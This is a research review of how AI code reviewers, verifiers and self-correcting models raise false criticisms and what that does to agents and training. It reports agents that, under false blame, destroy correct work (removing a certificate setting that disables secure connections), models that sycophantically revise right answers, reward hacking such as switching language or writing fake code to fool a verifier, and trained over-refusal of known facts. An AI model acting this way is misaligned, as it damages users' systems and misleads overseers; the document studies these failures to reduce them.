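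| Reviewer | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 0.9% | 18.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with self-review | 0.6% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 4.5% | 25.2% | 63.4% |

With self-review, GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,600 comments, or roughly nine per pull request. A developer would see one bad comment in about every 18 pull requests if GPT-5.4's verdicts are right, but nearly two per pull request if DeepSeek's are.

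The lower figures are probably too low. The judges had instructions to label a comment "noise" only if it seemed really annoying or unhelpful, and otherwise to call it valid. Jain and colleagues also showed, in their work on student feedback, that model judges tend to accept bad criticism.

Human judges might not be able to settle whether a comment is a false report. When three expert developers sorted 60 of the comments, pairs of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the labels. Claude matched the majority on 71.7%. One comment in the "noise" group warned that a change to Django would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7, if the project still supported them. The statement about Python is true, but the comment is useful only if the project does still support those versions.

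The two versions also have different results for asking the model to check its own review for missed bugs. In the first, this raised the share of known bugs that GPT-5.2 found from 27% to 33%, but lowered the share of its comments that were useful from 84% to 66%. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the useful share fell from 74% to 48%. In the second version, self-review raised both detection and usefulness for all four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge in both versions and gave GPT-5.2's one-pass reviews nearly the same score each time (83.6% and 81.7%), so a more generous judge probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The self-review itself may have worked differently. The second version's instructions did tell the model to report only bugs it was confident about in its first pass.

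A reviewer with a low noise rate can still be poor at finding bugs. In the second version, the judges rated an average of 78% of comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs, compared with about a third for the best systems.

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, used a stricter idea of a bad comment. The judge labelled a comment "fabricated" if it made a factually wrong claim or referred to code that the reviewer had not seen. A correct comment that no human reviewer had made counted as plausible, not as an error. Kumar tested eight models on 100 pull requests:

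| Model | Fabricated comments | Human-flagged problems found, seeing only the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 31.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 22.3% |

The other three models fell within the same range of fabricated comments. Most of the eight models are now old, and the set-up may have encouraged them to invent problems. The prompt told them to report only problems they could trace to a specific line, but it also asked for four to six per pull request. A model that found only two real problems could meet that target only by adding ones that weren't real. Kumar did not test a prompt without the target, so its effect is unknown.

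Kumar also found that all eight models scored worse overall when the prompt included more of the surrounding code, and advises giving reviewers only the change. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, but the two tests gave models very different access to the code. Kumar's models received extracts that a program had chosen in advance, in a prompt of at most about 2,500 tokens (word fragments), and could not look anything up. OpenAI's reviewer could open whichever files it needed and run the code. A few extra extracts may distract a model without providing the information it needs to assess the change.

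Chowdhury and colleagues tried to measure noise in the field, using pull requests written by coding agents. Their data had 19,450 review comments, which their abstract wrongly describes as pull requests. They analysed 3,109 pull requests after removing bots that don't review code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes another study that also had 19,450 comments, from 3,177 pull requests.

Developers merged 45% of the pull requests that only bots had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues classed a comment as "signal" if it was about matters such as crashes, security, performance or design. In 59 of the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that developers had closed without merging, less than 30% of the comments were signal.

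This is weak evidence about how many reports were false. Chowdhury and colleagues found the signal by searching for keywords and then checking the matches by hand, so a correct comment that used none of the keywords counted as noise. They also did not measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Developers may have abandoned some of the 98 before any person took an interest, which would explain why those had no human review and were not merged.

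### How many false alarms will developers tolerate?

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried reviewing code with a simple prompt before building its own reviewer. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the result as a flood of vague suggestions, invented syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The new system gives up to seven specialized reviewers lists of what not to report, and a coordinating model removes findings it classifies as false, speculative or trivial. In its first month, the system reported about 159,000 findings in 131,000 reviews, or 1.2 per review.

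Developers at Cloudflare can override the reviewer by writing "break glass", and they did so for only 0.6% of merge requests (another name for pull requests). This rate shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, but it doesn't measure how many of the 159,000 findings were real. The reviewer usually approves code even when it has minor complaints, so developers can ignore a false one without overriding anything. They also use the override to ship urgent fixes, whether or not the reviewer has made a mistake.

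Linux developers disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable, and their argument over Sashiko's hit rate continued in the comments on LWN, a Linux news site. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) compared Sashiko with Coverity, a conventional bug-finding program. He argued that a higher rate of false alarms is acceptable from a tool that can look up related code and interpret variable names. He also thought some false alarms are useful because they can show that the code needs an explanatory comment. His example was a Sashiko report that correctly described a problem that could not yet occur.

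Another commenter, pm215, replied that a false alarm takes the same effort to handle whichever tool produces it, because someone has to understand the report, establish that it is wrong and dismiss it. In pm215's view, a cleverer tool is just as much a waste of time unless it has a lower false-alarm rate in practice.

pm215 and pbonzini are arguing about different parts of OpenAI's formula. pm215 is talking about the effort of checking reports, and a bogus report isn't easier to check because it came from a more sophisticated tool. It may take longer if its argument is more elaborate. pbonzini's case is stronger if Sashiko's correct reports concern deeper bugs than Coverity's, because a larger saving can justify more false alarms. Neither gave figures for this. pbonzini said he had used Coverity much more than Sashiko, and that his view of Sashiko might be too rosy.

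The confidence a reviewer expresses in a report may matter more than its average accuracy. In *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) worried about false reports that are convincing enough to make developers break working code. A user called Paf replied that they had not yet seen Sashiko be wrong when it reported a definite bug that had to be fixed. Paf found its tentative comments less reliable, though they often pointed to code that was hard to read. This is one person's impression, but if it holds more widely, maintainers could require an answer to firm reports and make answering tentative ones optional. That would be better than a single rule for every comment, and easy to test by recording the outcomes of the two kinds separately.

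### Unsolicited security reports

A company that runs a reviewer on its own code has to check the false alarms itself, so it has a reason to reduce them. Someone who uses a model to look for security flaws in another group's software does not have that reason, because the maintainers check the reports. A correct report may earn the sender a reward or public credit, so sending one can be worthwhile even when its chance of being correct is far too low to justify the maintainers' time.

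Real flaws are also rare in mature software, which lowers precision further. If one report in 20 is real and each takes two hours to check, maintainers spend 40 hours checking reports for every real flaw they find. Rejecting reports at a glance would save time, but Trębacz's experience suggests that maintainers would also reject some correct ones.

A working demonstration, such as a program that triggers the flaw, makes reports faster to check even if the senders are right no more often than before. If running it takes 15 minutes and shows whether the flaw is real, checking time falls from 40 hours to five for each real flaw. Senders who have to produce a demonstration will also discover some of their own false alarms.

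A demonstration program can show that a crash happens without showing that an attacker could cause it in normal use. Cloudflare tells its security reviewer to report only problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous", and to leave out risks that depend on unlikely conditions. It found that without such limits, the model produces a stream of theoretical warnings that developers soon learn to ignore. Many of those warnings could describe the code accurately, so a demonstration has to show the harm as well as the bug.

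## What happens when a false criticism is acted on?

A developer who recognizes a false criticism loses only the time spent checking it. The harm is greater when a person or an agent believes the criticism and changes work that was already right. For example, some of the fixes that Farrag's models proposed for correct programs would have broken them. But reviews also lead people and agents to fix real faults, so the value of reviews depends on how much the resulting changes help compared with how much they harm.

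### Repairs and breakages

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both the programs that review fixed and those it broke. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, then review their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. Hidden tests showed whether each program worked before and after the review.

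| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

Claude's reviews raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's reviews lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%.

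Part of this difference comes from how good the drafts were to begin with. Let p be the share of drafts that work, R the share of failing drafts that the review repairs, and B the share of working drafts that it breaks. Then:

change in pass rate = (1 − p) × R − p × B

The review helps only if R is more than p/(1 − p) times B. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier is 3 when 75% of drafts work and 19 when 95% do. Only ten of Claude's drafts failed, so GPT-5.5's review would have done net harm even if it had repaired all ten. If Claude had reviewed its own drafts as well as it reviewed GPT-5.5's, repairing 79% of the failures and breaking 6% of the working programs, it would have repaired about eight and broken about six. The net gain would have been about two programs instead of 21.

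GPT-5.5 also broke a larger share of Claude's working drafts (12%) than of its own (7%). The quality of the drafts does not explain the difference. Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tended to rewrite a program when unsure. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window with one that failed.

The reviewers returned only code, so we can't tell how many of these breakages came from mistaking correct code for buggy code. The prompt may have encouraged needless changes, because it asked for inefficiencies as well as bugs and did not ask the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needed changing. Some repairs were trivial, such as one in which Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test program from reading the solution.

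### Models that revise their own answers

Researchers first studied this problem in models that criticize themselves. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer without outside feedback, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Only nine of GPT-4's initial answers were wrong, so Reitich calculates that the first round must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

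Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop the models from revising right answers, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) supports this conclusion. Five models did 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points better when told whether their first answer was right than when left to reflect on it.

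Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics problems. Revision can also ruin many right answers even when overall accuracy rises sharply. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on the mathematics problems while changing 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. This was possible because more than four fifths of its first answers were wrong.

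*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that self-correction improved the results of five newer models on most tasks. It worked best on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On these puzzles, no model turned more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned 13.25% of its answers from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right at first, so it lost more than a third of its right answers, and it gained slightly fewer than it lost.

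One plausible reason is that a model can check a puzzle solution against the stated conditions, whereas on other questions it may have only a vague doubt. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports a similar contrast in older models. Under social pressure, they changed right answers to wrong ones at a rate of 30.1% on questions about cause and effect but only 2.1% on mathematics.

Newer models still differ in how much a second review helps. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a simulator's errors matter. In that test, a second review by GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while one by GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

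### Correct work under false accusation

An agent can do more damage than a model that only rewrites an answer, because it can delete files and change running services. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in which an agent's finished work is falsely blamed for a later problem. Every scored run starts with verifiably correct work. The agent can find records that support the work, but it cannot reach the facts that would refute the accusation.

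In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's certificate setting for a mismatch and asks the agent to resolve it. The agent's files include the ticket that approved the setting, but the evidence that would show whether the leader is right is on the certificate provider's dashboard. The agent should leave the setting alone and ask for that evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting, even after acknowledging that it had no replacement certificate and that the removal would disable secure connections.

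Before testing any model, Mao and colleagues fixed a list of later events for each task, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website. After each run, they replayed these events on what the agent had left behind and measured harm as the fraction that failed. All 60 connections fail if the agent has removed or altered the certificate setting, and otherwise all succeed. The measure depends on what the agent did, so an agent that apologizes but leaves the work alone scores zero harm.

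Fourteen models ran the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share of runs with any damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made a harmful change. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often already cited evidence that their work was right, as in 59% of Claude Opus 5's damaging runs. Another model judged whether they had cited such evidence, and it agreed with experts in about 88% of the runs the experts checked.

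Damage also varied with the software around the model. Grok 4.5 did damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent. Mao and colleagues also conclude that agents protect work they have just completed less well than work they inherit with saved evidence, but their results only partly support this. Agents used evidence less on work they had just completed, yet the average harm to that work was about one point lower.

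Mao and colleagues then tried three protections on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each in four coding agents:

| Protection | How it works | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | Tells the agent to find new, checkable evidence in its workspace before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
| Gate | Blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
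| Gate with live signal | Blocks them when the recent transcript suggests that the agent is accepting false blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

These protections may work less well in practice than in the benchmark. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would get a perfect harm score. The evidence rule also fits the tasks unusually well, because the deciding facts are always outside the workspace and an agent that follows the rule will never make the harmful change. If the accusation were true but the proof were on the provider's dashboard, the rule would block a necessary repair.

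The 60% figure is not an estimate of how often false review comments cause damage, because the benchmark used accusations scripted in advance rather than comments from a reviewing model. Many of the accusations applied pressure through authority, urgency or repeated blame, and none named a remedy. A false review comment usually points to particular lines and often suggests a fix. That may make it easier for the agent to refute, as Liu and Gao's results suggest, or easier to obey, because the comment tells the agent what to change.

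### Standing firm without ignoring real bugs

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models with both valid and mistaken complaints, which a fair test of an agent's resistance to criticism requires. In multi-turn coding with a simulated user, standard agents edited files after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Most of these edits were wasteful rather than destructive. In the two models with reported figures, mistaken complaints led the agent to break a working requirement only 5% and 8% of the time.

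Bui also asked the models how confident they were that a patch met each requirement, before and after a complaint that gave no failing case. Confidence fell about as much for requirements the patch met as for those it didn't. In signal detection terms, the complaint shifted the models' criterion without improving their sensitivity.

Simply telling an agent to stand firm makes it reject more criticism, including valid criticism. Gemini 3.5 Flash, given instructions of this kind, left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of the valid bug reports that arrived during unfinished work. These percentages come from few reports, but Bui found the same trade-off in a larger test on exam questions. As Bui strengthened the instructions, the models rejected more mistaken hints but also more valid ones.

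In Bui's alternative, Thinking-in-Bets, the agent privately lists claims about its work before it reads the user's reply, and records its evidence for each claim and its confidence in it. If the agent was confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it runs a check. If it was already unsure about the part in question, it fixes that part.

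The timing of the list turned out to be crucial. In one experiment, the five models together received mistaken complaints about 75 sound reports and calculations and valid complaints about 25 flawed ones:

| Method | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| List written after reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| List written before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

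An agent that has already read the complaint apparently tends to write a list that agrees with it.

In the experiment closest to code review, a simulated reviewer challenged one requirement of a finished patch, and hidden tests showed whether the challenge was valid. Standard agents broke the requirement after 9% to 21% of mistaken challenges. With the list, agents broke it after 0% to 9%, and the share of patches that passed all tests rose for three of the four models and fell slightly for the fourth.

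These rates are lower than most in CAVE-Bench, perhaps because Bui's agents could test their work, although the two studies also used different models. Writing the list too early can also lock in unfinished code. Agents sometimes copied an earlier mistaken complaint into a later list as fact.

### Alert fatigue

People can also act on a false criticism, but more of the evidence is about people who stop paying attention to criticism. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research on the "cry-wolf effect", in which people respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said, "you get flooded with false positives, and then you miss the real issues". *ConceptRM* (2026) gives the same danger as a reason to filter model-written reviews, but does not measure it.

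If false alarms lead developers to skip a critic's comments, developers may miss real bugs. Suppose one critic reports 80% of real bugs but makes so many false reports that developers read only half of its comments. Another reports 50% of real bugs, and developers read 90% of its comments. If developers skip comments at random, they learn of 40% of the bugs from the first critic and 45% from the second.

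It is unclear how often developers reach that point. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those asked how they responded to AI comments on code they were reviewing, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and 4% mostly ignored them. When asked about the quality of their reviews, 78% of respondents said AI had improved it and 4% said AI had made it worse.

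This is evidence against a general collapse of trust, though not against fatigue. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and people may overstate how carefully they check. Of the respondents, 56% said code review drained them more than it did before AI-assisted coding. Newman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the volume and quality of AI-written code, so false comments may have little to do with it.

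Records of behaviour would be more convincing than surveys. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and found that their approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved. A similar study of model-written comments could test for alert fatigue by checking whether developers dismiss more correct comments after a run of false ones.

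People can protect an agent from false criticism if they read it first, much as contractors working with CriticGPT deleted some of its comments. But that safeguard is often missing. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about using AI for reviewing, 23% had it post comments automatically, without edits. Some interviewees also described code authors who passed review comments straight to their coding agents. When both happen on the same change, an agent can act on a false criticism that no person has checked.

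## How does training create or reduce overcriticism?

Developers can train a critic to be more accurate, but a badly chosen reward or an unbalanced training set can teach it to invent faults or reject too much. Its errors can then spread to other models, because developers also use critics' verdicts to train them. The usual method for training both is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely.

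### When inventing a fault costs nothing

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks mathematical proofs. To train its verifier, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them with a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap scores 0. The verifier has to summarize the problems it finds and then give a score. If its answer is in the right format, its reward is

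1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

This reward discourages the verifier from rejecting correct proofs, since a score of 0 for a proof worth 1 earns nothing. But the reward doesn't depend on which problems the verifier reports in its summary. Suppose a proof has a fatal error in its fourth step, and the verifier scores it 0 because of an imaginary error in the second. The verifier gets the full reward, just as if it had found the real error. So when a proof is flawed, training gives the verifier no reason to report the real error rather than a false one.

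Shao and colleagues' remedy was to reward the explanation too:

1. They trained a first verifier with the reward above.
2. Mathematicians scored its written analyses 0, 0.5 or 1. A second rubric asked whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score.
3. Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these quality scores.
4. They then trained the verifier further, with its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for its analysis.

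A correct score cannot make up for an invented fault because the terms are multiplied. In the example above, the reward falls from 1 to 0 if the meta-verifier recognizes that the second step is fine.

The new reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, but its scores for the proofs were only as accurate as before. There is no sign that the reward made the verifier reject fewer correct proofs. The gain in quality may be somewhat overstated, because the meta-verifier that measured it also supplied the reward, and the verifier may partly have learned what this particular meta-verifier accepts.

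Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to train the model that writes proofs, which tended to call its own flawed proofs correct. They had it assess each proof it wrote, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately describes its flaws gets 0.24, while one that calls the same proof correct gets nothing. A model that writes a correct proof but rejects it over an invented fault gets 0.76 instead of 1.

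The other use was to label new proofs without human help. The verifier analyses each proof many times to improve its chance of catching subtle errors, but this also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, at least one of 16 analyses will do so for 56% of correct proofs. The procedure therefore gives a proof a low score only if enough analyses report problems that a majority of meta-verification checks confirm. Without that step, false alarms would become training labels, and the next verifier would learn to repeat them.

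### Other ways to reward a critique

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to image verifiers. It finds that meta-verification works better when the verifier marks the fault with a box on the image than when it describes the fault in words. A plausible reason is that a box is easier to check.

Another option is to reward critiques that lead to correct revisions. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a model revises an answer several times using the critique, and the critique's reward depends on how many revisions are correct. This made Qwen2.5-7B better at both answering mathematics questions and critiquing answers. However, a false criticism can still earn a reward, because a capable model may ignore it and revise the answer correctly.

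*ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model according to how its answer changes after a round of criticism. The model gets the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer, a smaller one for keeping a right answer, and the largest penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The penalty for staying wrong is deliberately weak, because a strong one could teach the model to revise blindly.

### Training data that makes a verifier harsh

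Kong and colleagues provide direct evidence that training can change how harsh a verifier is. While building a verifier to grade the proofs in their benchmark, they trained several versions of one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and tested each on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training. The last two columns below are calculated from their error rates, with rejection as the "yes" response:

| Version | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d' | c |
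|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 48.4% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 34.5% | 32.7% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| With more error-prone proofs added | 43.2% | 20.2% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| With correct proofs added too | 18.6% | 23.0% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 20.6% | 15.0% | 1.9 | −0.1 |

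Rewarding only the verdict made the verifier catch more flawed proofs, but mostly by making it more likely to reject proofs overall. Rewarding its reasons as well, through meta-verification, improved detection slightly and left the false-alarm rate about the same, which fits DeepSeek's result. Meta-verification addresses invented faults in flawed proofs, so reducing the rejection of correct proofs may require a different method.

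The harshest version of the verifier was also trained on proofs that Kong and colleagues had chosen because they were hard to judge, and most of these contained errors. A verifier that earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one should reject an unclear proof if most of the unclear proofs in training were flawed. If 80% of the training proofs are flawed, the best policy in training is to reject a proof even when the evidence is up to four times as likely to come from a correct proof as from a flawed one. The same policy would be overcritical on a set where half of the proofs are correct.

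To balance the data, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the mathematicians' suggested corrections and kept about 1,200 that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted. The false-alarm rate then fell from 43.2% to 18.6%, while the miss rate rose by less than three points. There were so few test proofs that the small differences in the table could be chance, but the drop in false alarms is large.

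The last row also shows that false alarms tend to recur on the same proofs. The eight passes unanimously accepted 79.4% of correct proofs. If each pass had accepted 81.4% independently, they would have unanimously accepted only 19%.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, also guarded against imbalanced data when they used NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to build a successor to DeepSeek's system. They kept every usable example in which a verifier scored a proof 0.5 or 1, but only some of those in which it scored a proof 0. Their data included 52,016 examples of meta-verification. When training the model to write proofs, they largely followed DeepSeek's reward but dropped the part for self-assessment.

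The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, just above the gold-medal threshold. Its verifiers estimated about 32, because they gave too much credit to two proofs that official graders awarded one point each. A separate panel of models made the same mistake. Two problems are too few to show a general tendency toward leniency, and the competition score doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifiers rejected during the search.

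### What a harsh verifier does to the model it trains

When a verifier's verdicts serve as the reward for another model, each false alarm withholds a reward from a correct answer. Let a be the verifier's false-alarm rate and b the chance that it accepts a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p gets a reward for a right answer with probability p(1 − a), and for a wrong one with probability (1 − p)b. Its expected reward is therefore

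p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b)

The factor 1 − a − b is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, it is 1. If the verifier rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the factor is 0.5, so a given gain in the model's accuracy raises its expected reward by half as much as it would with a perfect verifier.

False alarms do particular harm on hard problems. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, each with a 10% chance of being right, and the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. If the verifier also accepts every right answer, the chance that no attempt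 gets a reward is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it rejects half of the right answers, each attempt has only a 5% chance of a reward, and the chance that none gets one rises to 0.95⁸, or 66%.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in real training, also with eight attempts per problem. A widely used rule-based checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, and often fails to recognize the same answer in different words or notation. Early in training, this checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, while language models that rechecked the answers found none for 35%.

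Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how random verifier errors affect a whole course of training. In their simplified model of GRPO, the sign of 1 − a − b determines whether the language model improves. If 1 − a − b is positive, the language model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, but more slowly. If it is zero, the language model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the language model gets worse.

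The same analysis shows that false alarms slow the last stage of training more than wrong acceptances do. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's rewards. When nearly every attempt is right and there are no false alarms, the spread is small, so the occasional wrong answer stands out. False alarms keep the spread large and mix the wrong answers with rejected right ones. According to Rad and colleagues' formulas, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about ten times as long in total with false alarms and about three times as long without them.

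Actual training runs end before every model has caught up. In Rad and colleagues' experiments on Python tasks, models trained with clean rewards scored 20.8. Models trained with a factor of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. Both kinds of error therefore lowered scores, and wrong acceptances lowered them slightly more.

### How often training verifiers reject correct answers

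*Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, brings together 58 studies of errors in the verifiers used for training. The rates it reports vary widely:

| Verifier and material | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, same mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% |
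| Weak language model with a medical rubric | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak language model with a science rubric | 4.4% | 19.8% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers and language models mostly by accepting wrong ones, but this pattern is not reliable, because the reward model doesn't follow it. The rate of false rejections also depends on the subject. Rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but 42% to 65% in general science.

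Simple software choices can matter as much as the type of verifier. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The share accepted ranged from 54% to 95%, mostly because the checkers handled spaces differently.

Xu and colleagues found that, of 226,000 answers the checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. This figure reflects the checker's precision, not its false-alarm rate. During training, about 20% of all attempts were correct answers that the checker rejected.

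To reduce these errors, Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck every rejected answer. Using it during training raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. For the first model, nearly all of the gain came from a test that Xu and colleagues had built from hard-to-check answers, the kind that the old checker had failed to recognize. Its scores on the other three tests rose or fell by about one point.

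Developers can also keep the verifier unchanged and adjust for its errors. One method in *Checking the Checkers* sends about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier, estimates the false-alarm rate, and corrects the training signal. When a verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, the correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. The method assumes that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected, and in a related test, it failed when wrong reference answers followed the model's own mistakes.

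### Rejecting one kind of correct answer

Systematic false alarms favour some kinds of correct answer over others, while random ones affect every kind equally. Suppose half of a model's correct answers are fractions and half are decimals, and the verifier's false-alarm rate is 50%. If the rejections are random, correct fractions and correct decimals are each rewarded half the time. If the verifier instead rejects every fraction and accepts every correct decimal, the model learns to stop writing fractions. The measured false-alarm rate then falls towards zero, even though the verifier hasn't improved.

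Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model learned to pad its response with repeated words, which kept the language detector from identifying it as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

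Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false alarms affect accuracy much as random ones do, mostly by delaying learning. They found that systematic wrong acceptances can do more harm. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. But they also point out that a model cannot learn a subject from a verifier that rejects every answer in it, because no correct answer earns a reward.

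The best evidence of lasting harm comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). Yue and Vance trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. When lenient model judges graded the answers, the trained models almost never said "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

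One strict judge accepted only answers that it thought at least 98% likely to be correct. The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of these correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the former capitals that it had previously answered correctly in questions outside the training set. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

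Yue and Vance then changed only the verdicts on those 12 training answers, using a grader about as strict overall as the answer key. The model refused 5% of former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. This shows that the verdicts on those 12 answers caused the refusals, rather than general strictness.

The reward explains part of the effect. Even if a model is always right about a kind of question, it gets more reward by declining when the verifier rejects over half of its answers. But refusals rose more than this predicts. With a stricter grader, rejecting four of the 12 answers raised refusals from 31% to 85%. The models seem to have learned to decline questions about former states in general, even though only some of their answers were rejected.

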